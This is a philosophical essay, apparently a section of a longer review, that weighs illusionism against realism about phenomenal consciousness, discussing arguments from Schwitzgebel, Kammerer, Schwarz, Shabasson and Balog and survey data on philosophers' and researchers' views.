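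Schwitzgebel (2022), in *How to Defeat Higher-Order Regress Arguments for Skepticism*, compares the regress to one in Hume. Merchants make mistakes in long sums, so Hume concluded that we should have a tiny doubt even about 7 + 5 = 12. But we might also have misjudged how much doubt is appropriate, which adds another doubt, and Hume thought an endless series of these would leave us with no confidence. Schwitzgebel answers that each doubt may be smaller than the last. If we subtract 5 percentage points from full confidence, then 2.5, then 1.25 and so on, our confidence never falls below 90 per cent. Later reflection might also restore some confidence, by showing that an earlier doubt was excessive. Or we might have no reason to go beyond the first few levels. He thinks all three replies have counterparts for consciousness. The Moorean argument requires the existence of experience to be obvious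 enough that no argument against it should persuade us, but not as obvious as anything could be.

Kammerer replied in the comments on Schwitzgebel's post that at each level the illusionist has a positive argument against the special relation to experience that the realist claims to have. These arguments all support the same conclusion, he said, so he isn't adding up small doubts. He also said that it doesn't help the realist if the doubts shrink from level to level, because at some level people have no intuitions left to appeal to.

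The last point seems weak. If we put "it is obvious that" nine times in front of "7 + 5 = 12", nobody has an intuition about whether the result is true, but this gives us no reason to doubt the sum. So Kammerer's case rests on the positive arguments, and their force depends on what one already believes about consciousness. A dualist who accepts causal closure believes that neither pain nor acquaintance with pain affects what people say, so the coincidence argument applies to the claim of acquaintance as much as to the claim of pain. A physicalist realist thinks that pain helps to cause the judgement that one is in pain, and that this is also why the judgement seems so obvious, so for them the argument has little force at any level.

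Kammerer's third step is also demanding. Illusionists rely on disputed theses too, including causal closure and the rule of simplicity. A realist who may not use a disputed theory in reply will fail to persuade an illusionist, but a person can know something without being able to prove it to an opponent.

### What people are certain of

Wolfgang Schwarz had proposed that stimulating our senses makes us certain of special propositions, which we then think of as facts about our experiences. Kammerer offered three counterexamples. People sometimes mistake a sudden cold sensation for pain. They believe they see their surroundings in more detail than they do. Some people deny having phenomenal experiences at all.

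Schwarz, in *Kammerer on acquaintance and certainty*, replies that the first kind of mistake is about classification. Someone may know what gnocchi are made of and how people eat them but not know whether they count as pasta. Similarly, someone can misjudge how many pens they see on a desk and still be sure what the scene looks like to them. Schwarz suggests finding what we are certain of by asking which situations our present experience rules out. If you are reading indoors, you can rule out that you are skiing down a slope with snow ahead of you and wind in your face. He admits that the certainty fades when the difference is small. For example, you may not be able to rule out feeling very slightly warmer than you do.

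Kammerer granted in the discussion that people are extremely confident about such things, but not 100 per cent certain. He attributed the impression of complete certainty to the innate theory of mind that, in his view, also makes illusionism so hard to believe.

Their disagreement about 100 per cent matters less to illusionism than it might seem to. An illusionist can also be sure that they aren't having the experience of skiing, since skiing would put their senses and brain in a very different state, and people are good at telling such states apart. But the illusionist denies that either state is felt. Schwarz agrees that his proposal leaves this open. On his view, we become certain of something, but not under the label "phenomenal experience", so a person could have this certainty and still be an illusionist. The easiest certainty to defend is therefore that a person is in one state rather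 than another, which nobody in the dispute contests.

A realist who wants more has to claim infallible knowledge of the felt quality itself. Anna Giustina has developed such an account, in which a basic form of introspection gives people infallible knowledge of how their experiences feel. Beghetto argues that the illusionist will reply that we are also deluded about being infallible, and will cite cases in which people get their own experiences wrong. Giustina must then answer with either a notion of infallibility that is compatible with illusionism or one that undermines her claim that introspection gives us knowledge.

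Infallibility can be compatible with illusionism. "Nobody is ever wrong about a felt quality they are acquainted with" would be true even if nobody were acquainted with any, just as "Every passenger arrived safely" is true of a plane that flew empty. A realist might reply that the knowledge is too basic to involve classifying the experience, and so can't misclassify it. But then it is hard to say what the person knows. If the knowledge includes the fact that the experience is felt, that is already a classification, and an illusionist thinks it is the wrong one.

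### A chamber that swaps pain and pleasure

Strawson and Searle think illusionism is incoherent, while Shabasson argues in his 2024 paper that realism is. A realist can say that a person's awareness of an experience is fallible or infallible, and can keep both the experience and the awareness or only one of them. Shabasson argues that none of the four resulting versions of realism makes sense.

Shabasson tests the view that awareness is fallible by imagining a chamber that you enter for ten minutes. On one setting, you are in an excruciatingly painful state, but the machine makes you aware of it as highly pleasurable, and you later remember and report it as pleasurable. On the other, you are in an intensely pleasurable state but are aware of it as agony. Shabasson bets that you would choose the first setting. If so, you care only about the awareness, and the supposed painful state makes no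 difference to what the ten minutes are like for you. He calls this the "otiosity problem". An anonymous reviewer suggested that the painful state might be real even though it has no effects. Shabasson answered that the question is whether the state explains anything about what it is like to be in the chamber, which is separate from whether it causes anything.

This is a new form of the charge of idleness. Rey and Chalmers asked whether experience explains what people do and say, while Shabasson asks whether, on the fallible picture, an experience even explains how things feel. Many realists will agree that it doesn't, because they already think that a pain nobody could feel as painful isn't a pain. They will take the chamber to show that awareness and experience can't be separated in this way.

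Realists who think introspection is fallible can also accept small errors and deny that the chamber is possible. Kammerer's blindfolded student, who takes the cold of an icicle for pain, makes a brief mistake when he is frightened and not attending closely. It doesn't follow that he could be completely wrong for ten minutes about whether he was in agony. Shabasson may ask why error should stop at any particular point. A realist who says that experience partly makes up our awareness of it has at least the beginning of an answer, since that awareness could then be incomplete or confused but could not be the reverse of the experience.

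Shabasson's conclusion is also narrower than a denial of feeling. He says that what your time in the chamber is like for you depends on your awareness, so it is still like something. Someone could reply that the felt quality belongs to the awareness and that there was never a separate experience behind it. This is another of his four pictures, and he rejects it on other grounds, so the chamber shows that realism is incoherent only if his arguments against the remaining pictures succeed. His objection to the picture of infallible awareness is that nobody can fit the experience and the awareness together coherently. This is a real gap in realist theories, but many people would find it easier to believe that philosophers have described pain badly than that pain has never hurt.

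### Balog's a priori case

Balog argues that we can know illusionism is false without any scientific evidence. Part of her case is that a thought about a present pain contains the pain. In *The Abolition of Phenomena* she connects this with Descartes, who held that he could not be wrong that he was thinking, even if he was deceived about everything else. She says that when she reflects on her thought that new intelligent species might come into being, she can't be wrong about having it, or mistake it for a thought about maple syrup, because the thought is part of her reflection on it. Likewise, she says, if she reflects on feeling angry, she knows that she isn't a zombie and isn't feeling languid.

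She considers a more cautious statement of illusionism: "I am aware of what appears to be pain, but there is no pain." She thinks this fails too, because her idea of what appears to be pain comes from her awareness of an experience, and an experience that appears to be pain is pain. She attributes illusionism's appeal to its third-person vocabulary. Talk of representations and processing makes a mistake about pain sound like any other mistake, and hides that we understand what illusionists are denying only because we have attended to our own experiences.

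She also warns that if people can be wrong about a pain they are attending to, they might be equally wrong about what they are thinking. Reasoning would then break down, including the reasoning that led to illusionism. Studies showing that people misjudge their motives or the detail at the edge of their vision don't worry her, because they don't concern an experience the person is attending to at the time.

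The comparison with thought supports her less than she suggests. Judging that I am thinking about new species involves thinking about them, whether or not there is anything it is like to do so. Illusionists accept that people have thoughts, so they can accept Descartes's argument. But judging that I feel angry involves feeling angry only if the judgement contains the feeling, and Descartes's argument doesn't establish that. Illusionists can also doubt felt qualities without doubting thoughts, because they doubt felt qualities on the grounds that these resist explanation and explain nothing, and neither is true of thoughts.

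Balog anticipates part of this. She says that if illusionists accept containment for thoughts, they must explain why it seems just as clear for pains when it is false. That is a reasonable demand, and Shabasson and Kammerer try to meet it with their theories. But a missing explanation is a reason to think illusionism incomplete, and Balog had promised to show that it is false a priori.

### If the datum is fallible

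Realists may have to give up the claim that they can't be wrong that experience exists. They could still treat experience as a datum since, as Goff pointed out, data in other fields are fallible too. An experienced birdwatcher who records a rare gull may be mistaken, but we don't cross out the entry merely because nobody can explain how the gull got there and it isn't needed to explain anything else that happened that day.

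The evidence of introspection doesn't have to be certain to outweigh the case for illusionism, only stronger than that case. Suppose the case for illusionism, taken alone, would make someone 80 per cent confident in it (odds of 4 to 1), and introspection, taken alone, would make them 99 per cent confident that they have felt experiences (odds of 99 to 1). If they start from even odds and the two kinds of evidence are independent, the combined odds of illusionism are 4 to 99, a chance of about 4 per cent. If introspection would make them only 90 per cent confident, the chance of illusionism is about 31 per cent, and at 80 per cent the two sides are level.

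The calculation is reasonable for the argument from mysteriousness, which is that felt qualities fit badly with science and involves no claim about why people report them. But the argument from idleness undermines the evidence itself. If introspection would lead people to report experience whether or not it existed, those reports leave the probability of illusionism at 80 per cent. The birdwatcher's notebook entry counted as evidence even though he was fallible, but it wouldn't if we learned that he had written "rare gull" that morning before looking out of the window.

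Giving up certainty therefore weakens some realists' positions much more than others'. Physicalist realists and interactionists think that experience helps to produce introspective reports, so a fallible datum is enough for them, provided they are right about how it does this. Epiphenomenalists can't say this, because they relied on acquaintance to supply evidence that doesn't depend on causes. If acquaintance can mislead, they need a reason to trust it that a zombie wouldn't equally have. A realist who admits to being fallible does better to challenge the premise that our judgements can be explained without experience than to accept it and still insist that experience is a datum.

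### What philosophers and scientists think

Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, report the views of 1785 English-speaking philosophers from around the world on 100 questions, although not everyone answered every question. According to *Materialism remains the majority view but only just* (2021), a post on the blog Conscience and Consciousness, 32.1 per cent accepted or leaned towards non-physicalism about the mind. Another 15.9 per cent were undecided, preferred some alternative or thought the question too unclear to answer, and the remaining 52 per cent or so favoured physicalism. The non-physicalists were dualists (roughly 24 per cent of the whole) and panpsychists (roughly 8 per cent). Fewer than 5 per cent of respondents chose eliminativism about consciousness.

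PhilPapers' *Survey Results* warns against inferring that physicalism has lost ground since the 2009 survey, when only 27 per cent rejected it, because the two surveys drew on different populations. The figures do show that most physicalists are not eliminativists. Kammerer, in *La conception illusionniste de la conscience phénoménale*, agrees that illusionism is still very much a minority view, though philosophers now often list it among the main options. The size of the majority is weak evidence that experience exists, since illusionists also expect nearly everyone to believe in it. It is better evidence that few philosophers who know the arguments find them strong enough to overcome that belief.

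*An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state* (*Neuroscience of Consciousness*, 2022) reports responses to 22 questions put to consciousness researchers at the 2018 and 2019 meetings of their main academic association. The 166 who responded differed considerably about how to define and study consciousness.

Tim Bayne, who studies consciousness himself, questions the concept in *What if 'consciousness' isn't real?* (*Scientific American*, September 2026). Like Schwitzgebel, he accepts that we can explain the term by examples. But he says a good scientific concept groups together things that share an underlying nature, and "consciousness" may group things that don't belong together, leave out things that do, or both. He suggests that this may be part of why researchers can't agree on which animals or machines are conscious. He cites a 1988 paper by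 the philosopher Kathleen Wilkes, who argued that ancient Greek, Mandarin, Croatian and English before the seventeenth century had no synonym for "phenomenal consciousness". Mapudungun, an Indigenous language of Chile, has the word *rakizuam*, which covers some of the same ground but also includes an awareness of one's dependence on other people and on nature. Bayne grants that missing words prove nothing by themselves, since none of these languages had a word for quarks either.

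Bayne asks whether scientists should organise their work around the concept of phenomenal consciousness, and he allows that the concept may turn out to be a good one. His doubt is closer to what Irvine and Sprevak call discourse eliminativism than to illusionism. His linguistic evidence supports Loginov's claim that phenomenal consciousness isn't part of common sense. But Chalmers's first premise is about pain, and people could be certain of their pains without having a general word for everything that feels like something. If Bayne's worry proved justified, felt pains and felt tastes might both exist but have nothing important in common, and both the realist and the illusionist would have been wrong to treat them as one thing that either exists or doesn't.

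Kammerer notes a related problem in the French essay. Some definitions of phenomenal consciousness make illusionism plausible but trivial, while others make it hard to believe. Niikawa concluded from a similar observation that the dispute is mostly about words. Kammerer disagrees. In his exchange with Schwarz, he said that illusionists should define phenomenal consciousness by examples, as Schwitzgebel does, and still deny that it exists. He thinks when we attend to the examples, we can't help conceiving of them as states we know in a uniquely immediate way, and that nothing in us fits this conception. He returned to the problem of definition in a 2025 paper, which Closer To Truth's *Kammerer’s Introspective Illusionism* quotes as claiming that phenomenal states "are not to be found anywhere in reality".

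Even if Kammerer is right about the conception, a realist could give up the claim that we know pain immediately and still believe in pain. People revised their idea of the Sun when they learned that it doesn't circle the Earth, but they still believed in it. Kammerer has to hold that a pain we don't know immediately would not be what anyone meant by a felt pain. A person with a toothache may find that harder to accept than the possibility that they have misunderstood how they know about the pain.
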